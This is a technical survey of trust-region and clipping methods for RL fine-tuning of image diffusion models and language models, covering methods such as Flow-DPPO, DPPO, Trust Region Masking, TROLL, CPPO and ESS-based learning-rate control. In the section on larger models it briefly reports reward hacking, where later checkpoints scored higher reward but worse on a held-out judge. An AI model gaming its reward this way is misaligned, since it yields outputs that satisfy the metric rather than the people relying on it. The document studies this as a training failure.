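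Clipping may not fully explain why GRPO-Guard damaged the images less, because it also used a lower learning rate. On SD3.5 it used 0.0001, compared with 0.0003 for Flow-GRPO, and on FLUX.1 it used 0.0002. The two methods reached about the same reward after the same number of steps, so GRPO-Guard did not simply learn less. But smaller updates might reach that reward with less damage to the images, and only a baseline with the same learning rate could rule this out.

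An ablation on the SD3.5 text task is evidence that the ratio contributes to over-optimization. Centering the log-ratio noticeably reduced the fall in the gold score, and evening out its spread reduced the fall further, although the reward rose slightly more slowly. Reweighting the denoising steps without correcting the ratio, as an earlier method did, raised the reward faster but led to over-optimization much sooner.

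### Limiting the exact divergence

Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, replaced the ratio test with a direct limit on KL divergence. A training program already computes the old and current means, so the exact divergence |d|² / 2σ² takes almost no extra work. (Language models have such large vocabularies that similar limits there rely on approximations.) Flow-DPPO drops a sample from the update when two conditions hold:

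- The KL divergence at that denoising step is above a threshold.
- The ratio has already moved in the direction its advantage favors, so it is above 1 for a positive advantage or below 1 for a negative one.

The argument for this rule is that a ratio depends on which sample happens to be drawn. In the earlier example with a divergence of 0.02, 31% of true ratios fell outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2, although the distribution had moved equally far for all of them. Ping and colleagues argue for the rule using a clip range of 0.2, but their Flow-GRPO runs used 0.0001, so premature clipping of this kind is unlikely to explain how those runs behaved.

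The random draw still affects Flow-DPPO through the second condition. The Gaussian formulas imply that a very small step that raises a sample's probability increases the divergence only if log r is greater than the KL divergence. When log r is between zero and the KL divergence, the step would move the current mean closer to the old one, but the rule blocks it anyway. This discrepancy is negligible when the divergence is small. Ping and colleagues propose a corrected rule but leave testing it to later work.

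The experiments compared methods on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, with two samplers, Flow-GRPO's and CPS, which adds less excess noise. The "several rewards" runs also trained on three measures of image quality and agreement with the prompt.

| Model and training | Before | Flow-GRPO | GRPO-Guard | Flow-DPPO | CPS with clipping | CPS with Flow-DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5, GenEval2 only | 12.4 | 56.6 | 85.8 | 78.9 | 74.8 | 84.1 |
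| SD3.5, several rewards | 12.4 | 39.9 | 47.8 | 48.1 | 44.6 | 51.6 |
| FLUX.2 9B, GenEval2 only | 25.4 | 84.5 | 82.8 | 85.1 | 82.7 | 92.6 |
| FLUX.2 9B, several rewards | 25.4 | 46.8 | 49.0 | 57.7 | 47.1 | 55.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval2 only | 23.3 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 91.6 |

Flow-DPPO scored higher than ordinary clipping in every row with either sampler, though sometimes by less than a point. GRPO-Guard clearly won one comparison, on SD3.5 with GenEval2 alone. With Flow-GRPO's sampler, Flow-DPPO also stayed closer to the starting model. On SD3.5 with GenEval2 alone, its final KL divergence from that model was about half of Flow-GRPO's.

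For these runs, Ping and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.0003 for all models and list no exception for GRPO-Guard. On SD3.5, GRPO-Guard still far outscored Flow-GRPO and had a higher PickScore on unrelated prompts (19.94 compared with 19.33), so a lower learning rate does not fully explain its advantage there. The outcome was reversed on FLUX.2, where training on GenEval2 alone lowered GRPO-Guard's PickScore on unrelated prompts from 20.05 to 18.45, while Flow-GRPO's rose to 20.84. The learning rate and the clip range of 0.000004 were both higher than the settings GRPO-Guard's developers used for comparable tasks, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

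Flow-DPPO's lead could come as much from a tighter limit as from a better measure of distance. Its threshold with Flow-GRPO's sampler is 0.0000001. The reported divergences of fully trained models from their starting points are all below 0.004. Totals would be larger for models that had changed so much, so these figures are probably averages over the latent too. If so, the threshold corresponds to a total KL divergence of about 0.007 on SD3.5. By comparison, Flow-GRPO's clip does almost nothing until the total reaches several units.

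The sampling setup weakened ordinary clipping even more. To speed up training, it made only three denoising steps per image random, all in the first, noisier half, where Wang and colleagues had found that clipping rarely triggers. The comparison with Flow-GRPO may therefore be close to comparing a strict limit with no limit. A fairer test would use a clip range of about 0.000002, which is roughly as strict as Flow-DPPO's threshold on SD3.5.

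Other experiments support a strict limit that still lets samples pull the policy back. With the CPS sampler on SD3.5, tightening the threshold from 0.00001 to 0.0000001 slowed early learning but made training more stable and the final result slightly better. Training collapsed when the second condition was removed, because the rule then dropped every sample past the threshold, including those that would have pulled the policy back. Flow-DPPO also kept improving when the trainer used each batch twice, while the clipped methods leveled off or got worse. A trust region matters most when samples are reused, so this may be the best evidence that Flow-DPPO limits updates more effectively than clipping.

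### Evidence that one-sided clipping still helps

Clipping can still be better than no clipping when its upper bound has almost no effect. In *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 2 using PPO with and without clipping. The clip range was 0.0001, as in Flow-GRPO. The rewards measured whether objects had the requested color, shape or texture. On all three tasks, the runs with clipping were more stable and earned more reward, and their advantage grew during training.

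The lower clip bound may matter more than the upper one. A positive advantage moves the mean toward a sample, with a gradient that shrinks as the mean gets closer, but a negative advantage moves the mean away, and the gradient of the log-probability grows with distance. A true importance ratio would counter this growth by shrinking toward zero as the sample became less probable. An averaged ratio stays near 1, so the lower clip may be all that stops the mean from moving further away. This would explain how clipping could stabilize these runs and still fail to prevent over-optimization in Flow-GRPO.

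The comparison measured the reward that the models were training on, so it is evidence about stability and learning but provides little evidence about image quality. In a separate test on four animal prompts, Gupta and colleagues found that PPO with clipping produced the least varied images of the methods they compared. Their method, LOOP, also clips but generates several images per prompt, and with four images it achieved higher reward and more variety. Clipping alone therefore didn't keep the policy from settling on a narrow set of images.

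### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models also generate by denoising, but they start from a row of masked tokens and fill in several at a time, in no fixed order. The probability of a finished response is the sum over every order in which the model could have filled it in, which is far too many to compute. Training programs estimate it by masking random parts of the response and checking how well the model predicts them. The importance ratio then becomes

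r ≈ exp(current estimate − old estimate)

In *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that noise in the difference between the estimates can bias the GRPO objective as well as increase its variance. Exponentiation exaggerates upward errors, so noisy estimates tend to make the ratios too large.

Noise could also make the clip fraction meaningless. Suppose the policy hasn't changed, but the difference between the estimates has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. About half the ratios would then fall outside the clipping range, with 23% below 0.8 and 27% above 1.2. Using the same random masks for both estimates would remove this noise when the weights are identical and reduce it when they are close.

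Liu and colleagues reduced the noise by fixing 5% of the tokens in advance, using text the model generated earlier, and filling in the last part of each response in a single step. This also cut training time by 13.1% compared with the fastest method they tested.

A second error comes from the context, and better estimates don't remove it. During generation, the model usually fills in the tokens it is most confident about first, so random masking produces partial responses that the model would rarely have encountered. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback*, point out that recreating every real step would remove this mismatch but take about 256 passes through the network for a typical response. They recreate only a few steps, favoring those where the model was least certain, and use the same partial response to compute the current and old probabilities.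 With one update per batch, the ratio is then exactly 1 and "the clipping is inactive", as in ordinary language models.

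## December 2025 onward: what token ratios miss in large vocabularies and long responses

Exact divergences are harder to compute for language models than for image models, because a language model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary at every step (151,936 tokens for Qwen3). Ordinary clipping checks the probability ratio of the sampled token, which can be a poor guide to how probabilities have changed across the rest of the vocabulary. Small changes at each of thousands of tokens can also add up over a long response.

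### A one-sample estimate of total variation

At one position in a response, let μ be a token's probability under the rollout policy and π its probability under the current policy, so the ratio r is π / μ. Averaging the distance of r from 1 over the tokens that the rollout policy would draw gives

sum of μ × |π / μ − 1| = sum of |π − μ|

which is twice the total variation. Half of |r − 1| for one sampled token is therefore an estimate of total variation from a single draw, and a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 tests whether that estimate exceeds 0.1.

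The table shows this estimate for the two changes from Qi and colleagues described earlier, assuming that the probabilities of all other tokens change in proportion.

| Change | Token drawn | Chance of drawing it | Ratio | Estimated total variation | True total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 | the rare token | 0.01% | 100 | 49.5 | 0.0099 |
| | any other | 99.99% | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.0099 |
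| Common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80 | the common token | 99% | 0.81 | 0.096 | 0.19 |
| | any other | 1% | 20 | 9.5 | 0.19 |

The estimates average to the true value, but no single draw gives it. When the sampler draws the rare token, the estimate is 49.5, although total variation can't exceed 1. In the second case, a negative advantage can keep lowering the common token's probability until it falls below 0.792.

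*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of |r − 1| as the chi-square divergence minus the square of twice the total variation. Because the chi-square divergence divides each squared change by μ, the standard deviation for the rare token is about 50 times the average. Such tokens are common in aggregate. In samples from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 7.8% of the tokens had a rollout probability of 0.01 or less.

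To test whether clipping these tokens slows learning, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and removed both the upper and lower clipping limits for tokens with a rollout probability below 0.1. The model learned substantially faster, and this worked better than removing either limit alone. Removing only the upper limit kept the policy's choices varied but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but the policy's choices then lost their variety and the reward dropped.

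Qi and colleagues also list the tokens that clipping affected most often, and argue that clipping interferes with reasoning. The lists include numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", but also "the" and the comma. A raw count favors any frequent token, so the lists are weak evidence that clipping disproportionately affects reasoning words.

### DPPO's mask

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which uses the same rule for tokens that Flow-DPPO uses for denoising steps. It drops a token's outward update when the divergence from the rollout policy at that position exceeds a threshold δ. The rule would be PPO's clip if it used |r − 1| in place of the divergence.

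Storing the full distribution for every token would take too much memory, so DPPO estimates the divergence in one of two ways. The binary estimate treats all tokens except the sampled one as a single outcome. Its total variation is just |π − μ|, and its KL divergence is

μ × log(μ / π) + (1 − μ) × log((1 − μ) / (1 − π))

The top-K estimate keeps the 20 most probable tokens under the rollout policy, adds the sampled token if it is not among them, and merges the rest. K is 20 because vLLM returns at most 20 probabilities per step.

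Neither estimate can exceed the true divergence, because merging tokens lets a rise in one token's probability cancel a fall in another's. The top-K estimate understates total variation by at most the merged tokens' total probability, averaged over the two policies. In one run, the top 20 tokens held an average of 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so the typical gap was tiny.

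With a total-variation threshold of 0.15, DPPO keeps the rare token's update (0.0099) and drops the common token's (0.19). A KL threshold of 0.05 gives the same result, since the binary KL divergences are about 0.009 and 0.18. However, most of the large-scale runs with total variation used a threshold of 0.2, which would allow the common token's fall from 0.99 to 0.80, just as ordinary clipping does.

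Yao and colleagues rewrite the binary total-variation test as a clip range of 1 ± δ / μ, which is narrow for common tokens and wide for rare ones. At δ = 0.15, the range for a token with rollout probability 0.99 is about 0.85 to 1.15. For a token at 0.01, the upper limit is 16 and the lower limit is below zero, so no drop in probability can trigger the test. The same is true of every token whose rollout probability is below δ. Training could cut a token's probability from 0.1 to one in a million without triggering this version of DPPO, while the binary KL version would be triggered once the probability fell to about 0.03.

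### Which updates cause the collapse

The tests on 1,460 solvable problems that showed the importance of the reference policy also included two methods with no limit on updates: a policy gradient with importance weights, and CISPO, which also caps the weights. Both collapsed as the gap between the trainer and the inference engine grew, while DPPO kept the gap small and reached almost perfect reward. This suggests that a trust region is still needed at the small learning rates common for language models, often around 0.000001.

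Qi and colleagues then looked for the least restriction that would prevent the collapse. Starting from the uncapped policy gradient, they dropped a token only if it came from a low-scoring response and its probability had fallen by at least 0.5 since sampling. This affected at most 0.5% of updates, and training became stable. With a threshold of 0.8, training still collapsed. These large falls were also more common when the reward was less stable, but the effect of dropping the tokens is better evidence of cause than this correlation. A likely reason for the collapse is that strongly penalizing a token the model considers probable damages what it has already learned.

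This test does not show that ordinary clipping would have missed the harmful updates. A token's probability cannot start above 1, so if it falls by 0.5, its ratio is at most 0.5. A clip measured from the rollout policy with a lower limit of 0.8 would have removed all of these updates. The case against ratios therefore rests more on the learning-speed experiment and on direct comparisons between DPPO and GRPO.

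### Larger models and learned rewards

Qi and colleagues made those comparisons in five setups with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems. All methods set their limits relative to the rollout policy. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached better final results in all five setups. GRPO collapsed in one setup and CISPO in another. DPPO's results barely changed when its threshold varied from 0.10 to 0.20 for total variation or from 0.05 to 0.15 for KL divergence, while GRPO was more sensitive to its upper clip limit. The top-K estimate performed no better than the binary one.

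They also trained two chat models using scores from a reward model. DPPO raised the reward faster and further than GRPO for both models. For Qwen3-4B, they tested the checkpoint from step 150 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's.

| Model | Reward at step 150 | Reward at step 450 | AlpacaEval win rate at step 150, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
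| Before training | | | 59.4% |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 45.2 | 77.1% |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 70.3 | 80.9% |

Later checkpoints had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. DPPO therefore doesn't prevent over-optimization, and it may reach it sooner because it raises the reward faster.

### Why length makes the guarantee useless

TRPO's bound concerns the states that a policy visits, which for a language model are the texts written so far. If the total variation at every position is at most α, the text before token t can differ by up to (t − 1) × α. The error from token t is at most proportional to this difference times α. Adding up the errors over T tokens gives the classical limit for rewards between 0 and 1:

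error ≤ 2 × T × (T − 1) × α²

This is the TRPO bound for a task of fixed length, with the square of the response length in place of 1 / (1 − γ)². At DPPO's threshold of 0.15 and a length of 4,096 tokens, the bound is about 755,000, so it can't explain why DPPO works.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived tighter limits in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. KL divergence adds up along a response, so if it is at most d at each token, it is at most (t − 1) × d for the text before token t. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation of that text is at most √((t − 1) × d / 2), which grows with the square root of the length rather than the length itself. A second limit also uses the KL divergence of the complete response, which can be much smaller than T × d for a response of T tokens if only a few tokens have changed.

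Their example is a 4,096-token response with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token and, for the second limit, at most 0.01 over the whole response. At most 0.7% of the probability can then move at any one token.

| Limit on the error | Formula for small divergences | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | T × (T − 1) × d | 1,677 |
| Square-root accumulation | (4/3) × T^1.5 × d | 35.0 |
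| Using the whole response's KL | 2 × T × √(d × whole-response KL) | 8.2 |

The new limits of 35.0 and 8.2 are still far above the highest possible reward of 1, although Li and colleagues describe them as non-vacuous. An update is guaranteed to improve the policy only if the surrogate's predicted gain exceeds the limit. In this example the predicted gain can't exceed about 4.5, because each token can contribute at most its average total variation, so even the limit of 8.2 is too high to guarantee improvement for any update. Li and colleagues also derive an adaptive limit from the average divergence at each position, and this limit could be low enough if most of the change came near the end of the response.

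A simpler calculation is more useful for monitoring a run. If the KL divergence of the whole response is 0.01, Pinsker's inequality limits its total variation to about 0.07, so the average reward can't rise or fall by more than about 0.07. This bound doesn't guarantee that the reward will improve.

### Dropping whole responses

Trust Region Masking computes the KL divergence at every token and drops the entire response from the update if the largest value exceeds a threshold. A variant uses the average over the response. Li and colleagues argue that dropping single tokens is not enough, because the two policies remain just as far apart at those tokens. But dropping the whole response doesn't bring the policies closer either, and only keeps unreliable samples out of the gradient.

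The guarantee also requires the KL limit to hold after every text the model could reach, including texts that no batch contains. Li and colleagues suggest that accepting more than 70% of responses gives reasonable confidence that it does, but one of their proofs shows why this is weak evidence. If the policies differ greatly after one very rare text and agree everywhere else, the average divergence is close to zero, and almost every batch would pass.

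The experiments trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics while vLLM generated the responses, and the main source of divergence was numerical differences between vLLM and the training engine. Training collapsed with ordinary clipping, which did worse than importance weights without a clip. With masking, training remained stable when the limit was 0.05 on the largest divergence or 0.001 on the average. At the looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002, neither test kept training stable alone, but using both did. This makes sense if the test on the largest divergence catches isolated jumps and the test on the average catches widespread drift. A limit of 0.05 is 500 times the value in the worked example, so these results support the method as a practical filter but not the guarantee behind it.

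Dropping whole responses also removes long responses more often than short ones. If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the limit, the filter drops about 10% of responses with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000. Li and colleagues recommend checking the rejection rate separately for different lengths, and they propose a variant that reduces this bias.

### Projection instead of a cutoff

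Both clipping and DPPO remove a token's gradient once it crosses a line. Two months before Trust Region Masking, Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, proposed a method that keeps the gradient. When the KL divergence at a position exceeds a limit, TROLL replaces the current distribution in the objective with the closest one inside the limit:

projected probability ∝ exp((η × log old + log current) / (η + 1))

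η is the smallest value that satisfies the limit. Suppose the old policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, the current policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the limit is 0.13. Then η is about 1, and the projected probabilities are about 0.75 and 0.25. The program differentiates through this calculation, so the token still contributes to the update. The projection alone would not stop the model from drifting, so an extra penalty pulls the model's actual probabilities toward the projected ones.

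Storing all 151,936 probabilities would take too much memory here too. TROLL keeps at most 64 tokens per position, and 5 to 10 usually cover 99.999% of the probability.

On held-out problems from the training collection, TROLL raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 64.0% to 69.1% with GRPO and from 60.2% to 71.5% with PPO. Results on seven other mathematics benchmarks were less consistent. Accuracy rose from 54.1% to 55.1% with GRPO and from 50.8% to 59.1% with PPO, but fell by 0.3 points with Dr. GRPO. On programming tasks, TROLL scored 7 to 18 points higher than clipping. It projected about as many tokens as clipping clipped, so the gains did not come simply from restraining more tokens. Becker and colleagues tested only dense models of up to 14 billion parameters, not the mixture-of-experts models where numerical jumps are worst.

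### A smooth penalty and a puzzling setting

Yao and colleagues replace DPPO's cutoff with a gradual one. Their method, DRPO, multiplies a token's gradient by

1 − |π − μ| / δ if the update moves the token away from the rollout policy

1 + |π − μ| / δ if the update moves it back

An update that pushes a token further from the old policy weakens as the token approaches the limit and reverses beyond it. An earlier method, SPO, does the same using |r − 1| / ε. For the token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, SPO's multiplier at ε = 0.2 would be −494, so one rare token could dominate the update. DRPO's multiplier at δ = 0.15 would be 0.93.

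In six setups, DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods, including DPPO and GRPO. A version that applied the penalty only outside DPPO's limit did about as well, which suggests that pulling tokens back matters more than weakening updates inside the limit.

The reported settings make this explanation hard to accept as it stands. Yao and colleagues give the threshold for DRPO as 12.5. If that number is δ in the formula, the multiplier stays between 0.92 and 1.08, because a probability can't change by more than 1. The penalty would then never reverse an update and would hardly differ from having no trust region, so it would be an inactive safeguard by the definition used here. The number may instead be a coefficient on a different scale. Checking the code before copying the setting should show which reading is right.

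The same experiments give mixed evidence on whether a trust region is essential. Training without one did well in some setups, and better than training with a ratio clip or hard mask, but performance dropped in three of the six. In the clearest case, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 25% to 17%.

### Stricter limits for early tokens

A change to a token affects everything written after it, so early changes affect more of the response than late ones. In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore loosen DPPO's limit over the course of the response. Their method, CPPO, divides the limit by a weight that falls from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last, so a limit of 0.15 rises to about 0.19.

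CPPO also gives each response a running budget. Ignoring the weights, suppose the limit is 0.15 per token and the budget adds 0.015 per token. After 100 tokens, the total allowance through the next token is 0.15 + 1.5 = 1.65. If the first 100 used 1.60, the next token can differ by only 0.05 before CPPO blocks an outward update. A long run of modest changes can therefore exhaust the budget even if no single token exceeds its own limit.

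The table shows each method's best average accuracy on three years of AIME problems. The 30-billion-parameter model could write up to about 16,000 tokens, and the others up to about 8,000.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9% | 8.9% | 24.0% | 38.2% |
| DPPO | 28.2% | 10.9% | 28.9% | 49.2% |
| Trust Region Masking, largest KL | 25.2% | 9.7% | 26.7% | 20.3% |
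| Trust Region Masking, average KL | 26.9% | 11.7% | 28.0% | 49.0% |
| CPPO | 31.9% | 12.8% | 31.1% | 54.8% |

CPPO's largest gain over DPPO came with the longest responses, as the theory would predict, but those responses also came from the largest model, so model size could explain the gain. Randomly assigning the same set of limits to positions was a better test. It lowered the score, so the order of the limits matters. Using KL divergence instead of total variation in the running budget gave similar results.

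Masking responses by their largest KL divergence did worse than GRPO on the 30-billion-parameter model. The model used a mixture-of-experts design and each response had thousands of tokens, so many useful responses may have been discarded because of a single numerical jump in each.

For the base models, Mao and colleagues set the budget from the 90th percentile of each response's own divergences, within a factor of two, so responses that have drifted more can get a looser budget. Mao and colleagues chose this to avoid blocking too much early in training, when divergences are large, but it weakens the limit when the policy is changing most.

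Xiangxin Zhou co-wrote DPPO, DRPO and CPPO, so the comparisons that favor DPPO over GRPO in the later papers are not independent confirmation.

### Changes among tokens that the sampler did not draw

The binary estimate still depends on which token the sampler draws. Suppose a position has three possible tokens:

| Token | Rollout probability | Current probability | Binary estimate if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
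| A | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

The true total variation is 0.42. If the sampler draws B, the binary estimate is 0.02, and DPPO treats the position as almost unchanged. But the sampler draws A or C 90% of the time, and drawing either one reveals the change. Large shifts in a peaked distribution usually involve tokens that the sampler draws often, which may be why the binary and top-K estimates performed alike.

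Both estimates can be far too low when the distribution is flat. If 1,000 tokens each have a probability of 0.001 and an update doubles half of them and reduces the rest to zero, the true total variation is 0.5. The binary estimate is 0.001, and the top-K estimate is at most about 0.02 because the changes among the merged tokens cancel. An average coverage of 99.4% doesn't rule out such positions, since a few where the model is very uncertain would barely lower the average.

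DPPO's test for outward updates has a related weakness, because it judges the direction of an update from the sampled token's ratio alone. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, calculate whether a small step on the sampled token k would raise the KL divergence from the rollout policy. If the advantage is positive, the rate of change is proportional to

(π of k − μ of k) + sum over all tokens of π × (μ − π)

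A negative advantage reverses the sign. The first term has the same sign as r − 1, so it reproduces DPPO's test. The second term accounts for the other tokens, whose probabilities also change when token k's does.

In the example, suppose the sampler draws B with a positive advantage. B's ratio is 1.2, so DPPO with the top-K estimate treats the update as an outward move and drops it. But the formula gives 0.02 − 0.29, or −0.27, so the step would reduce the divergence, and the predictive mask keeps it. The step raises B's score and lowers the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of the decrease falls on A, the token that has risen too far.

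With the binary estimate, the two direction tests always agree, so the correction only matters when a program tracks more tokens, and even then it rarely changes the decision. Across 61 trials, the tests disagreed on an average of about 82 of the 1,435 tokens outside the limit per trial. Divergence later rose for 34.2% of the disputed updates that the predictive test kept and 36.9% of those that DPPO's test kept. The predictive test did better in 38 of the 61 trials, and if the tests were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also report better accuracy than DPPO in four training setups, but the token-level evidence for their explanation is modest.

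## 2026: effective sample size as an alarm and a control in language-model training

Divergence limits such as DPPO's check one position in a response at a time, whereas effective sample size (ESS) summarizes a whole batch. It estimates how many equally weighted samples the batch's importance-weighted samples are equivalent to. In 2026, several groups computed ESS during language-model training to detect an approaching collapse and to adjust training automatically.

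Rasool Fakoor, Pratik Chaudhari and Alexander Smola had already used ESS as a control in 2019. Their algorithm, P3O, learned video games and simulated robot tasks from fresh and stored samples. Fakoor and colleagues, who adapted P3O to language models in 2026, explain that the original gave fresh samples full weight because the current policy had just produced them. P3O capped the weight of stored samples at the batch's ESS fraction, so they counted for less as the policy moved away from them. In language-model training, even fresh responses come from an inference engine whose probabilities differ from the trainer's.

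### Tokens or whole responses

A program can compute ESS from one weight per token or from one weight per response, which is the product of the response's token ratios. The results can be far apart. Suppose each token's log-ratio is independent and normally distributed with variance 0.001, so a typical ratio is within about 3% of 1. The ESS fraction for tokens is then

exp(−0.001) = 99.9%

Over a response of 1,000 tokens, the variances add up to 1, and the ESS fraction for responses is

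exp(−1) = 37%

The effective sample size (ESS) calculation should use the same weights as the training program. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) weights whole responses and therefore computes ESS from responses. The 2026 version of P3O weights tokens separately and uses token ESS, which does not fall just because responses get longer. But token ESS leaves out changes in the probability of the text before each token. It also counts tokens as separate samples, although all the tokens in a response share one reward. A batch of 64 responses with 1,000 tokens each can have a token ESS of 64,000 but contains only 64 rewards.

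A threshold set for token ESS is useless for response ESS, and vice versa. If the token ESS fraction is one half and the tokens' log-ratios are independent, a response of only 20 tokens has an ESS fraction of 0.5^20, or about one in a million.

Even a healthy run can have a low response ESS. In Huang and colleagues' longest task, a model solved mathematics problems using software tools, writing up to 12,288 tokens per response. The ESS fraction was 0.55 when the sampler had current weights. Independent differences of about 0.7% per token would be enough to cause this in a response of the maximum length. An alarm threshold of 0.5 would be only slightly below this normal value.

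### ESS falls before KL rises

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics using responses from policies up to 10 versions old. They capped each response's weight at 8 but computed ESS from the uncapped weights. The ESS fraction declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the rollout policy and the current policy then spiked, and reward and test accuracy dropped sharply. They saw the same order of events in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics with samples up to 12 versions old.

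The definitions partly explain this order. A few responses that become much more likely can lower ESS while barely changing the KL divergence. Small differences between token probabilities also compound when multiplied into a response's weight, but stay small in a per-token KL average. ESS should therefore tend to move before KL, whether or not a collapse follows.

A useful alarm must also not go off in runs that don't collapse. Huang and colleagues report that ESS stayed healthy in their stable runs. But they show the warning in graphs and give no lead time in steps, no alarm threshold and no count of false alarms. As a deliberate stress test, they ran the grade-school experiments on older graphics processors, where the inference engine and trainer disagree more, so the warning's timing could differ on newer hardware.

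### The crossing at step 11

Li and colleagues' October 2026 study of training-inference mismatch provides a specific threshold, a token ESS fraction of one half. In their Countdown runs, which trained Qwen3-1.7B with a stale sampler and importance weights capped at 2, the fraction fell below that level at step 11. They report that this was also when the model began to differ from one trained on fresh samples by more than ordinary randomness would explain. The difference was 1.4 times the noise floor at step 10, 24 times at step 20 and 152 times at step 30.

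They could measure the deviation only at saved checkpoints, which were five steps apart for this model, so the match at step 11 is accurate only to within about five steps. The evidence suggests that ESS fell as the trouble began, well before it was at its worst. ESS is still useful because a trainer can compute it at every step from probabilities it already has, while measuring the deviation requires training a second model on fresh samples.

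If log-ratios are normally distributed, the ESS fraction is exp(2m), where m is the average log-ratio. This formula put the crossing of one half at step 14, three steps too late. At step 11, m was −0.15, for which the formula gives an ESS fraction of 0.74. It doesn't reach one half until m is −0.35.

The formula was late because the policy's changes were concentrated in relatively few tokens. Suppose 2% of the sampled tokens have become eight times as likely, while the other 98% have a ratio of 0.857. The average ratio is 1, and the average log-ratio is −0.11, which gives an ESS fraction of 0.80 under the normal formula. But the average squared ratio is

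0.02 × 8² + 0.98 × 0.857² = 2

so the true ESS fraction is one half. The few large ratios contribute most of the squares but have little effect on the average logarithm.

Li and colleagues express the same effect as a series:

log(1 / ESS fraction) = −2m + (2/3) × c₃ + (1/2) × c₄ + ...

where c₃ reflects how lopsided the log-ratios are and c₄ how heavy their tails are. Both are zero for a normal distribution. At step 11, the first term was 0.30 and the others together were about 0.39, so the shape of the distribution mattered more than its average. A KL alarm would have the same weakness, because −m is the estimated KL divergence from the sampler to the trainer.

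### Slowing the learning rate

Huang and colleagues' method, VCPO (variance controlled policy optimization), uses ESS to adjust the size of each step:

1. Multiply the token ratios in each response to get its weight, without a cap.
2. Compute the ESS fraction of the batch.
3. Divide it by the ESS fraction from a step with fresh samples, which accounts for the normal disagreement between the engines.
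4. Multiply the learning rate by the square root of the result.

The square root comes from a common rule of thumb that, for optimizers such as AdamW, a batch four times as large supports a learning rate twice as high. VCPO applies this rule with ESS as the batch size. In the tool-use task, where the normal ESS fraction was 0.55, a batch with a fraction of 0.14 would get about half the usual learning rate.

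The rule slows training but can't stop it. ESS is never below 1, so with 64 responses per batch and a normal fraction of 1, the learning rate never falls below an eighth of its usual value, even when a single response carries all the weight.

VCPO also replaces the usual baseline with one chosen to minimize the noise in the weighted gradient. The new baseline gives more influence to responses with large weights and large gradients. It added 19% to the time per step in a test on the 7-billion-parameter model.

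| Task | Before training | Fresh samples | VCPO with old samples | Oldest samples | Saving in GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.6% | 38.4% | 41.9% | 10 versions | 37% |
| MATH-500 | 40.2% | 72.0% | 71.6% | 10 versions | 31% |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 5.3% | 26.7% | 27.8% | 2 versions | 60% |

VCPO also remained stable with samples up to 128 versions old. On MATH-500, the learning-rate rule and the new baseline each improved stability when added alone, so ESS explains only part of the improvement. A fixed learning rate ten times lower also made training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and reached a lower accuracy. That comparison didn't include moderate reductions, and a fixed rate equal to VCPO's average would better test whether adjusting the rate for each batch matters.

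Li and colleagues tested VCPO under harsher conditions, in which the sampler kept its initial weights for all 40 steps. Qwen3-8B reached 42.6% accuracy with VCPO and 51.0% with ordinary capped importance weights. Each method was run only once. Lowering the learning rate slows the policy's drift from the sampler, but the samples still come from the old policy.

### Capping weights and pulling the policy back

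For language models, P3O applies its ESS limit to every token, including those in fresh responses. For each group of responses that the trainer processes together, it follows these steps:

1. Divide each token's current probability by the probability that the inference engine recorded. Call this ratio r.
2. Compute e, the ESS fraction of these ratios.
3. Multiply the token's ordinary policy gradient by r or e, whichever is smaller.
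4. Add a KL penalty toward the rollout policy, with a coefficient of 1 − e.

If every ratio is 1, e is also 1 and the update is the plain policy gradient. If e is 0.9, tokens with ratios of 1 and 5 both get a weight of 0.9, a token with a ratio of 0.5 keeps its weight of 0.5, and the penalty's coefficient is 0.1. Unlike clipping, this cap never removes a token's gradient completely.

The penalty uses the k3 estimator, so it has no such cap. When e is 0.95, a token with a ratio of 0.001 gets a penalty multiplier with a magnitude of about 50, so it could outweigh many ordinary tokens.

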